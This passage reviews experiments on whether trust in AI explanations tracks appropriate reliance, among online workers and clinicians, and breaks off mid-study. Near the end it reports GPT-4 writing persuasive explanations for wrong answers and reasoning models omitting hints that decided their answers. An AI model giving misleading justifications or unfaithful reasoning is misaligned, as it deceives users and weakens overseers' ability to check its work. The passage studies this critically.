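Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment showed trust rising about equally with the acceptance of right and wrong advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found a less favourable pattern in 2021. Part of their task was to identify the main source of carbohydrate in a meal. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it when it named the wrong ingredient, but not significantly more likely to follow it when it named the right one. For people's overall decision about the meal, trust was not significantly related to reliance in either case. (In a separate 2020 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had found that people's ratings of a system did not predict how well they performed with it.)

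Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) compared students' reported trust in a chatbot with their reliance on it in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*. They gave 50 undergraduates 14 programming problems, each with a suggestion from the chatbot. Eight suggestions were right and six contained deliberate errors, such as a missing bracket or a faulty loop condition. Afterwards the students rated their trust in the chatbot and their satisfaction with it.

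| Correlation with | Trust in the chatbot | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Appropriate reliance | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| Underreliance | Not significant | Not significant |

Students who trusted the chatbot more followed more of its bad suggestions, but they were not detectably better at accepting its good ones. The same was true of students who were more satisfied with it, so choosing the chatbot version that students liked best could mean choosing the one that misled them most. Students' answers when asked directly whether they had accepted suggestions too readily correlated with overreliance (0.36) nearly as strongly as their reported trust did.

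With only 50 students, these estimates are rough. The correlation between trust and overreliance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. Pitts and colleagues propose a loop in which each accepted suggestion makes students more satisfied and more trusting, and therefore less careful with the next one. But they measured trust in the chatbot only once, after the last problem, so they could not observe it.

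Overreliance may also raise trust, so high trust after the task may partly reflect errors that students failed to notice. A student who overlooks a missing bracket will follow the bad suggestion and think the chatbot is dependable, while one who spots it will reject the suggestion and trust the chatbot less. This would help explain why students' general trust in AI, which Pitts and colleagues measured before the task, did not predict overreliance.

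## Whether trusted and preferred explanations lead to better decisions

A designer with two versions of an explanation may well keep the one that users trust or like more. That choice is sound only if users also make better decisions with it. Since about 2018, researchers have run controlled experiments, mostly with members of the public, to test whether they do.

### Judging the fat in a meal

The most direct test comes from Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75% of the time. Of the 102 people whose results counted, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 also saw explanations. Those 65 judged 12 meals with each of two kinds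 of explanation. Rule-like explanations listed the main sources of fat that the AI had recognised. Example-based explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar.

| | Rule-like | Example-based |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| People who trusted this version more | 65% | 35% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

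People trusted the rule-like explanations more, found them more helpful and preferred them overall, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them. The gap was 15 percentage points, or about one mistake for every two people, since each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. When the AI was right, people did 3 points better with the rule-like explanations, but that difference could easily be chance.

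Both kinds of explanation could expose an error. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Four photographs of fries beside a plate of churros make the mistake easy to see. A list of ingredients can also reveal a mistake, but only to someone who checks it against the photograph. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many people found checking too much effort and accepted the recommendation instead. The effort may even have made the AI seem more competent.

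Trust did track accuracy in the comparison of explained with unexplained advice. People who saw explanations of either kind trusted the AI more than those who saw none (3.56 against 3.17) and were more accurate (74% against 68%). Someone relying on trust scores would therefore have been right to include explanations, but would then have chosen the kind that let more errors through.

The rise from 68% to 74% is less certain than it looks, because only 19 people saw advice without explanations and the statistical test treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation does not have this problem, because the same 65 people used both. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated their experiments with almost identical set-ups and report that the main results were significant again.

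Preferences reversed when the task changed. Another 183 people saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted the AI's answer. They trusted the example-based explanations more (3.55 against 3.40), and 62% would have preferred that version for judging meals. They predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation. This task forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions can skip them. When 11 more people made the original decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the examples, perhaps because talking made them pay closer attention. So the ratings people give in a demonstration, where they are asked to look carefully at an explanation, may not even predict the ratings they would give at work.

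The meal experiment bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: explanations do not help, explanations make people follow advice whether or not it is right, and the explanations people like most are not the ones that help them most. Its results are evidence against the first claim and for the third. Other experiments support the three claims to different degrees.

### Whether explanations add anything to the advice

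Explanations brought people's accuracy on the meals close to the AI's 75%, but not above it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in study after study of explained advice:

| Task | People alone | People with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 75% | 87% |
| Predicting income | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Judging fat in meals | 46% | 74% | 75% |
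| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $232,000 | $200,000 |

With an AI this much better than the person, a gain in accuracy may show only that people agreed with it more often.

Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI and people were about equally good. Some participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and the rest answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The comparison group saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and other groups saw explanations as well. Each group had about 100 people.

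On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when highlighted words were added as an explanation. On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, which is called complementary performance. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

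Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, reached a similar result with predictions of risk. They asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that a defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court, and 732 people to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. They scored each estimate from 0 to 1 by subtracting its squared error from 1, so someone who always answered 50% would score 0.75.

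| Average score | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the algorithm's estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Without help, people judging defendants did no better than someone answering 50% every time. The algorithm's estimate helped them, but adding a list of the facts that had pushed the estimate up or down made no significant further difference in either setting. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) likewise found that AI predictions tended to help people and that explanations brought no clear extra benefit.

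Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, mostly agree. Schemmer's group reported in 2022 that people did better with explained AI advice than on their own, but no better than with unexplained advice. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were largest in tasks that involved making decisions. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task.

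*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes a more favourable meta-analysis of automation research by Sargent and colleagues, which found that making automation more transparent greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. But transparency there includes confidence ratings and displays of the raw data behind the advice, as well as explanations, and these additions give people something to check the advice against. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which would by itself have raised accuracy if the automation was usually right.

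These experiments do not show that explanations never help. Most of them compare explanations with advice alone or with advice plus a confidence figure, and a confidence figure is hard to improve on. It is quick to read, and some people in Bansal and colleagues' experiment used it to follow a simple rule, such as accepting any answer with confidence above 85%.

### Whether explanations raise reliance on right and wrong advice alike

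An explanation can leave average accuracy unchanged either because people ignore it or because it helps in some cases and hurts in others. Bansal and colleagues found the second pattern on beer reviews and logic questions. Explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw explanations were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only confidence figures. Most of these mistakes were easy for people to spot unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed them and learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people judging book reviews indicated that they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering logic questions.

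The comments also show little checking. Of the people in the sample who had seen explanations, only 5% mentioned using them to test the AI's reasoning, while 9% said the explanations had helped them skim the text. Skimming saves time but makes it easier to miss whatever the AI has missed.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), however, found no increase in reliance. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions. Some people could also see how the model calculated them, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom. Others saw only the result. In the first three experiments, the model used either two facts about the apartment or eight. For ordinary apartments, people who saw the workings of the two-fact model followed its predictions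 no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact model with its workings hidden.

Showing people the model's workings did harm when the model made a large mistake. The model priced an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, far too high because it counted every bathroom at full value. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the workings corrected this price less than people who did not, even though they could have noticed the error from the $350,000 figure.

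Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers drew attention away from the apartment. Two results support this explanation. In the experiment where showing the workings did no harm, people had to estimate every price before they saw the model, so they had already looked at the apartments. In the last experiment, a message pointing out the unusual layout removed the difference. People who miss an error because they are busy reading do not necessarily trust the model too much, and lowering their trust might not help them see the error.

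The claim that explanations increase reliance whether or not the advice is correct therefore holds for some explanations and tasks. It fits persuasive highlights on texts that people can skim, but is a poor fit for explanations that show the model's workings, which changed what people noticed more than how willing they were to follow advice.

### When better-judged reliance changes nothing

Even when people learn which advice to follow, their decisions may not improve. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each person gave a first answer and could then switch to the AI's. People alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from five bands of AI confidence, from 50% to 100%.

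When people could see the confidence figure, they switched to the AI's answer more often on cases where the AI was very sure. Without the figure, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. By this measure the figure improved calibration, but it did not improve accuracy. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so someone who rejected the AI's advice because it was only 55% confident fell back on an answer that was no better. When the AI was very confident, people had usually reached the same answer already, so its advice could do little to improve their accuracy.

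Zhang and colleagues then replaced the confidence figure with a SHAP chart showing how each fact had affected the prediction. People who saw the chart switched about equally often whether the AI was sure or unsure, much like people who saw nothing extra, and they were no more accurate. However, the chart group and the two groups it was compared with had only nine people each, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit.

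The confidence result suggests that no explanation is enough by itself. An explanation can show people when to doubt the AI, but to make better decisions they also need knowledge that the AI lacks. A student-support officer may know that a student has been ill, whereas an online worker reading eight facts from a census record has no such extra information. Zhang and colleagues tried to give some groups an advantage by hiding marital status from the AI and telling participants that they had done so. This made little difference, perhaps because one extra fact was not enough.

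### Whether people prefer the explanations that help them

Bansal and colleagues compared explanations generated by an algorithm with better ones written by a researcher. On beer reviews, 53% of people found the handwritten explanations useful, against 38% for the automatic ones. On book reviews the figures were 50% and 40%. Bansal and colleagues had not planned to compare these ratings and did not test the differences for significance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation on either task, so the preference did not predict better decisions. In the meal study, by contrast, people did worse at catching errors with the version they preferred.

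In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people were slightly more confident in the predictions of a simple model whose workings they could see than in those of a complex model whose workings were hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they followed both models equally closely. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices, so it is weak evidence that people had more confidence in the simple model.

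Green and Chen asked people how confident they were in their own decisions and how accurate they thought the algorithm was. Each person had seen a different set of 40 cases, so the algorithm's actual accuracy varied from person to person. In all ten combinations of five ways of presenting the algorithm's estimates and two kinds of decision, people's confidence did not rise with the quality of their decisions, and their ratings of the algorithm did not rise with its actual accuracy. In three combinations, the algorithm had been less accurate for people who rated it as more accurate, and in two, more confident people had made worse decisions.

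Most of these people never learned what had happened to the defendants or borrowers, so they had little to base a rating on. But one group saw the outcome after every case, and its ratings were no better. Explanations did not reliably help either. When the algorithm's estimates were better, people who saw explanations relied on it more for loans but less for defendants.

People do have some sense of their own performance, though. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* compared each person's confident answers with their doubtful ones and found that confidence and accuracy rose together (a correlation of 0.48). The two results are compatible, because a person may know which of their answers are less reliable without knowing how good they are compared with other people, or how good the AI is. This suggests that asking people about a single decision is more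 informative than giving them a trust questionnaire at the end.

Ratings of fairness have similar limits. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, people's ratings of an algorithm's fairness were not significantly related to how unequally it had treated Black and white defendants in the cases they saw. In 2024 Schoeffer and two colleagues studied how perceived fairness affects decisions about people's occupations. Explanations that drew attention to gender-related words made the AI seem less fair, and people who thought it unfair overrode it more often. But they overrode right and wrong recommendations alike, so perceived fairness, like trust, affected how much people relied on the AI without helping them judge when to rely on it.

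### When trust and accuracy rise together

Trust scores do respond to some real improvements. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 simulated missions. An automated adviser recommended one, and people learned after each mission whether the recommendation had been right. The adviser was 65% reliable for half of the people and 90% reliable for the rest. Everyone saw the adviser's scores for the vehicles, and half also saw how it had calculated each score, including which hazards on the route it had counted.

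The researchers counted a success when someone accepted a correct recommendation and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate.

| Change | Success rate | Reported trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From less to more reliable advice | 88% to 93% | 2.30 to 3.14 |
| From shorter to fuller explanation | 88% to 94% | No significant change |

The two changes had the same benefit, but trust rose only with the more reliable adviser. A manager who tracked trust would have concluded that the new adviser was better and that the fuller explanation was a waste of effort. Yet people who saw the fuller explanation also decided faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18, and rated the system slightly more usable. So usability, which is closer to satisfaction than to trust, was the better guide here.

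Part of the gain may come from how the researchers defined success, since the fuller explanation made it easier to see whether the adviser had left out a hazard. The fuller explanation did not help people reject bad recommendations. When the adviser was more reliable, they correctly rejected 65% of these with the fuller explanation and 67% with the shorter one.

In a 2025 study by Pharmer and colleagues, 72 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions using an aid that gave the right direction on 28 of the 32 occasions when a turn was needed. Students who trusted the aid more followed it more (a correlation of 0.45), and students who followed it more scored higher (0.62). The researchers reported that the correlation between trust and score, 0.36, was not significant, but it would be with 72 people. All three significance labels would fit a sample of between 20 and 30, so the correlations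 may come from only some of the students, or the labels may be wrong.

Either way, the link between trust and score is unsurprising, because the aid was right far more often than not and students who followed it would do well. Pharmer and colleagues also told the students beforehand that the aid took the rules for passing other ships into account. The students followed 61% of correct recommendations to turn left, which broke those rules, compared with 48% in an earlier study without this feature. They also accepted fewer wrong recommendations, 68% compared with 85%. A good explanation should produce this pattern, but the comparison is between two separate studies, and the aid's method had changed along with the instructions. A second experiment assigned 56 students to see or not see the aid's confidence. Seeing it made no significant difference to how often they followed the aid or how safely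 they steered.

### Objections to the experiments

Most of these results come from online workers who do small tasks for a few dollars and may not bother to read explanations. Bansal and colleagues did the most to address this problem. They paid a bonus for each right answer and a larger one for doing better than the AI, so blindly following it would forfeit money. Their logic questions took about a minute each, and only about a third of the people they recruited passed the screening and finished. Explanations still brought no significant gain. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid everyone a flat fee, so low motivation could more plausibly account for their results. Neither experiment shows what specialists would do with cases they know well, which experiments with doctors test more directly.

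The AI in the meal experiment was also simulated, so the researchers could decide when it would err and what its explanations would reveal. Real explanations are less tidy and may conceal the error. If so, people would probably catch fewer mistakes in practice than in the experiment. The results showing no benefit from explanations do not depend on simulation. Bansal and colleagues used LIME on real models for the reviews, and Zhang and colleagues also explained a real model. All of these explanations predate the fluent ones that language models now write.

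Fok and Weld raise a more serious objection, which is that deferring to a much better AI is sensible. People judging meals would have scored 75% by accepting every recommendation, slightly more than they scored with either kind of explanation. Catching mistakes did not make them more accurate on average than accepting everything would have, because they also rejected so much good advice.

Suppose that people in the meal experiment would have behaved the same way however accurate the AI was, and that the 3-point advantage of the rule-like explanations when the AI was right was real. The example-based explanations would then lead to better decisions as long as the AI was right less than about 83% of the time. Above that, the more trusted, rule-like explanations would lead to better decisions. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, their advantage would be about two percentage points, and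 they would be the better choice unless following a wrong recommendation did roughly four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A designer therefore can't tell which kind of explanation is better without knowing how accurate the AI is and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and users' trust ratings don't measure either.

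## Trust and diagnostic accuracy among clinicians

These results from online workers might not hold for clinicians, who can check an explanation against their own knowledge and whose wrong answers at work can harm patients. Most experiments with clinicians test only the effect of expertise, because they use old images or written descriptions and nobody's treatment depends on the answer.

### Dermatologists diagnosing melanoma

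A melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer that can look much like a harmless mole. In a 2022 study, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, to tell the two apart in magnified photographs (*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 2024). Most clinicians diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. The researchers did not tell them that the images were the same.

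- In the first phase, clinicians worked alone and marked the features that supported their diagnosis.
- In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis.
- In the third, they also saw an explanation. It named the features the AI had detected, such as grey patterns, outlined where they were, and indicated how strong the evidence for them was.

The AI first looked for these features, then diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two that suggest it. Its explanations therefore named the actual basis for its diagnosis, which many explanations do not.

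| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average trust in the AI's decision, from 1 to 10 | – | 6.72 | 6.95 |

Showing clinicians the AI's diagnosis improved their accuracy by about six points. Adding the explanation made no further significant difference, although clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often. They also agreed with more of its mistakes, but that increase could be due to chance.

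Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Both increases were statistically significant, but average trust rose by less than a quarter of a point, or about 3.5%, and average confidence rose by a similar amount. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. If a dermatologist's trust rises from 2 to 4 on one image and falls from 4 to 2 on another, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though average trust is still 3.

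Clinicians' trust also did not vary with the AI's certainty. The researchers counted a prediction as certain if the AI had strong evidence for at least one feature. In the third phase, when clinicians could see how strong the evidence was, their average trust was 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. If the uncertain predictions were wrong more often, as one would expect, well-calibrated clinicians would have trusted them less. Zhang and colleagues' online workers switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was very high, but they saw a percentage, which may be harder to overlook than a phrase about the strength of evidence.

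Trust depended much more on whether the clinician agreed with the AI. Across the second and third phases, it averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. When both diagnosed melanoma, clinicians also trusted the AI somewhat more if it named the features they had marked themselves in the first phase (a correlation of 0.23). So even specialists tend to trust an AI that shares their conclusions and reasons, which does little to help them when they are wrong.

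The fixed order of the phases weakens the experiment. By the third phase, clinicians were seeing the images for the third time and the AI's diagnoses for the second, and familiarity alone might have increased their trust. A comparison group that saw the diagnoses twice without explanations would have shown how much familiarity affected trust.

Chanda and colleagues argue that greater trust could lead more doctors to adopt such a system. This is a fair argument for explanations, because the AI's diagnoses did help. But the benefit to patients would then come from the diagnoses and would depend on the AI being as accurate in the clinic as it was in the experiment.

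### A biased model whose explanations showed the bias

An explanation should be most useful when the AI has learned something wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with one the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations on the X-rays and the other 231 to see none.

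Without AI, clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The standard model with explanations raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, but that gain includes any benefit from the predictions alone. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations recovered 2.3 of those points, which was not a significant improvement.

The explanations did reveal the problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, so a clinician who noticed this had good reason to ignore the prediction.

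Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students mostly rejected a biased model when its rules mentioned race and gender. The form of the explanation may account for the difference. Readers can see the bias directly in a written rule, but clinicians looking at a highlighted area of an X-ray have to work out what the model found there and whether it matters. Their expertise helps them judge whether a finding matters, but only once they know what the model found.

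### Boxes and example images

The form of the explanation also mattered in *Care to Explain* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024), a study of 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some doctors saw local explanations, with a box around the abnormal area. Others saw global explanations, with example images of the condition.

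When the AI was right, doctors made more accurate diagnoses with the boxes than with the example images. They also sided with the AI more often and took less time to consider its advice. But the boxes increased what the researchers call simple trust whether or not the advice was correct. Unlike reported trust, simple trust measures behaviour, specifically how quickly a doctor agrees or disagrees with the AI.

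Prinster and colleagues found no evidence that the type of explanation affected how confident doctors said they were in their diagnoses or how useful they rated the AI. The experiment had no group that received AI advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either type of explanation was better than none.

### What the favourable studies compared

Reviews of research with clinicians are more encouraging at first sight. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, examined 51 studies and counted the results of those that had measured each outcome directly:

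| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic performance | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

About two-thirds of the studies that measured diagnostic performance found an improvement. But the review includes studies that compared explained AI with either unexplained AI or no AI at all, and only the first comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. If clinicians do better with AI and explanations than they did alone, the AI's predictions may account for the whole gain.

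In one study that the review cites as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with an explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% to 88.5%. The review reports this as an improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, but 5.2 of the six points came from the prediction, and the 0.8-point gain from adding the explanation was not significant. When the explanation led neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

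Many of the other studies have different weaknesses. Thirty-three of the 51 had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight as low risk for bias. The neurosurgeon study is one of the eight. In another of the eight, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and made clinicians less accurate than when they saw only the AI's output, but it did not significantly affect their trust.

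Some results favour explanations. In a study of 16 clinicians, seeing similar past cases was associated with a rise in accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Radiologists looking for prostate cancer rated maps of influential image regions poorly and found no more lesions with them, but a separate group did better with explanations based on medical concepts. The groups had only ten and seven radiologists, so the contrast between them is weak evidence at best.

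In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the explanation by giving 223 doctors the same advice about chest X-rays with or without marks showing where the problem was. The marks improved the diagnoses of internal and emergency doctors, but made no significant difference to those of radiologists. This is good evidence that an explanation can help doctors who don't specialize in the task see what the advice refers to. However, all the advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether the marks would also have made doctors accept wrong advice.

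### When explanations lower clinicians' trust

Explanations increased clinicians' trust in AI in some studies but not in others. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured the effect. Five reported that explanations raised trust, two reported that they could raise or lower it, and three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. The positive results also partly reflect what doctors say about explanations in general. One of these studies asked 295 physicians in Taiwan about their intention to use explainable systems.

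A British group ran the two mixed studies with doctors and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some participants skipped explanations that were too complex or seemed irrelevant to the case. Others read them mainly to confirm what they already thought. In the second study, explanations made participants more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but didn't help them spot the wrong ones.

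Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that explanations should be clear enough to prevent blind distrust and open enough about the AI's limits to prevent blind trust. They also note that none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust was warranted. Without knowing this, a reader can't tell whether trust fell because the explanation confused people or because it showed them a real fault in the AI.

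*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) describes radiologists using an AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions. Their confidence in the AI rose when the explanation matched what they saw and fell when it exposed a mistake. Another type put them off because its format was too abstract.

### Doctors who ignored good advice

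Overreliance is not always the main problem. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience. Each rated 24 skin images on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating without an explanation, and could then revise their own. The AI was right on 19 of the 24 images, and the dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate.

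The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study made little use of the AI's advice. Their average accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to about 65%, when following the AI every time would have given them 79%. They corrected a wrong initial answer 10% of the time when the AI was right, and kept a right initial answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the figures for people who saw advice without explanations were 30% and 72%. The tasks were different, and Küper and colleagues counted a correction only if the dermatologist moved far enough along the scale, so part of the gap may come from the method.

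More experienced dermatologists reported less trust in the AI and relied on it less. They were better at resisting its mistakes, but years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy in diagnosing from photographs, either before or after the AI's advice.

Dermatologists who reported more trust accepted the AI's right advice more often and resisted its wrong advice less often. The paper states that trust explained 24% of the variation in accepting right advice and 21% in resisting wrong advice, but the test statistics reported with those figures imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures appear to be correlations, of 0.24 and −0.21, misreported as percentages of variation. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation close to 0.24 between trust and reliance among lay people predicting student dropout.

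In this experiment, greater trust would probably have improved accuracy anyway. The dermatologist started wrong and the AI was right in 1,384 cases, while the dermatologist started right and the AI was wrong in 569. If dermatologists had switched to the AI's answer 10 percentage points more often in both groups, they would have gained about 138 right answers and lost about 57, raising their accuracy by 1.5 points. So it can make sense to raise trust when the AI is clearly better than its users and they are ignoring it. Whether patients would benefit also depends on which errors changed, since missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole.

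### What expertise and stakes change

Clinicians differ most clearly from lay users in that they can be very reluctant to give up their own answers, and higher stakes may make them more so. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists valued explanations that resembled their own reasoning, but they would trust the AI only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as an alert for suicide risk.

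Few researchers have tested AI with explanations on patients whose care was still being decided. Ud Din and colleagues found four such studies among the 51 they reviewed. In one, 45 emergency doctors received an AI's reading of chest X-rays, with regions highlighted, while they were treating people who might have COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. In another, across three medical centres, diagnoses improved significantly. Two studies with opposite results cannot establish how real stakes affect doctors' use of AI advice, but the first suggests that doctors may disregard advice they would have considered in an experiment.

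Expertise does not seem to make people better judges of explanations. In a test of six kinds of AI output, 27 ophthalmologists often understood less than they thought, much like the online workers who overestimated their grasp of an AI's loan predictions. In a larger experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and highlighted regions, with or without figures, did not reduce their reliance on wrong advice. One reason may be that physicians don't look at explanations more when the AI's advice is unsafe than when it is safe, as an eye-tracking study found.

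## Explanations written by language models

Researchers designed most of the explanations in these experiments or computed them from the model that made the prediction. A language model can explain its own answers in text that reads well whether or not the answers are right. It can write an explanation for any conclusion and adapt it to any reader, length or tone.

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) gives an early example of a language model defending a wrong answer. One sentence describes two young boys throwing pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water. A second, shorter sentence says that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water, which plainly follows from the first. The researchers had GPT-4 explain the wrong answer, "neutral", which means that the second sentence might or might not be true. GPT-4 wrote that "neutral" was correct because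 the second sentence was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes. The explanation is about whether the second sentence is complete rather than whether it follows from the first, and a hurried reader could miss the change.

A student-support officer could get a convincing paragraph from a language model on why a student will drop out, and another on why the same student will graduate. A well-written case for either outcome is therefore weak evidence about the student. The officer gains more from a specific claim they can check, such as that the student has an unpaid fee.

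### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Suppose a system uses a student's postcode to predict that they will drop out, but its explanation is that the student failed four courses. Even if the student did fail them and does leave, the explanation is unfaithful because it omits the postcode, which the officer would want to know about. Faithfulness is a stricter standard than the fidelity that Lakkaraju and Bastani measured, because their misleading rules matched nearly all of a model's predictions without mentioning the facts it used.

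Many language models now write out reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that these steps, though easy to read as a record of how the model reached its answer, may be rationalisations that justify the answer without revealing where it came from. It compares the model to a person who lists logical reasons for choosing a product when subtle cues in the surroundings had influenced the choice.

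A fluent chain of reasoning can leave out the fact that decided a model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at the cases where adding the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, and the rates may differ for other kinds of hint.

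Readers need a faithful explanation to know whether a system is using the wrong facts. They can sometimes judge whether an answer is right without one, but only if they can check the steps they are given, as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author thought of it.

### More agreement without more accuracy

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether written explanations help people who already have the AI's prediction. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a set income. GPT-4o supplied the predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanation appeared word by word to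 encourage people to read it. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each.

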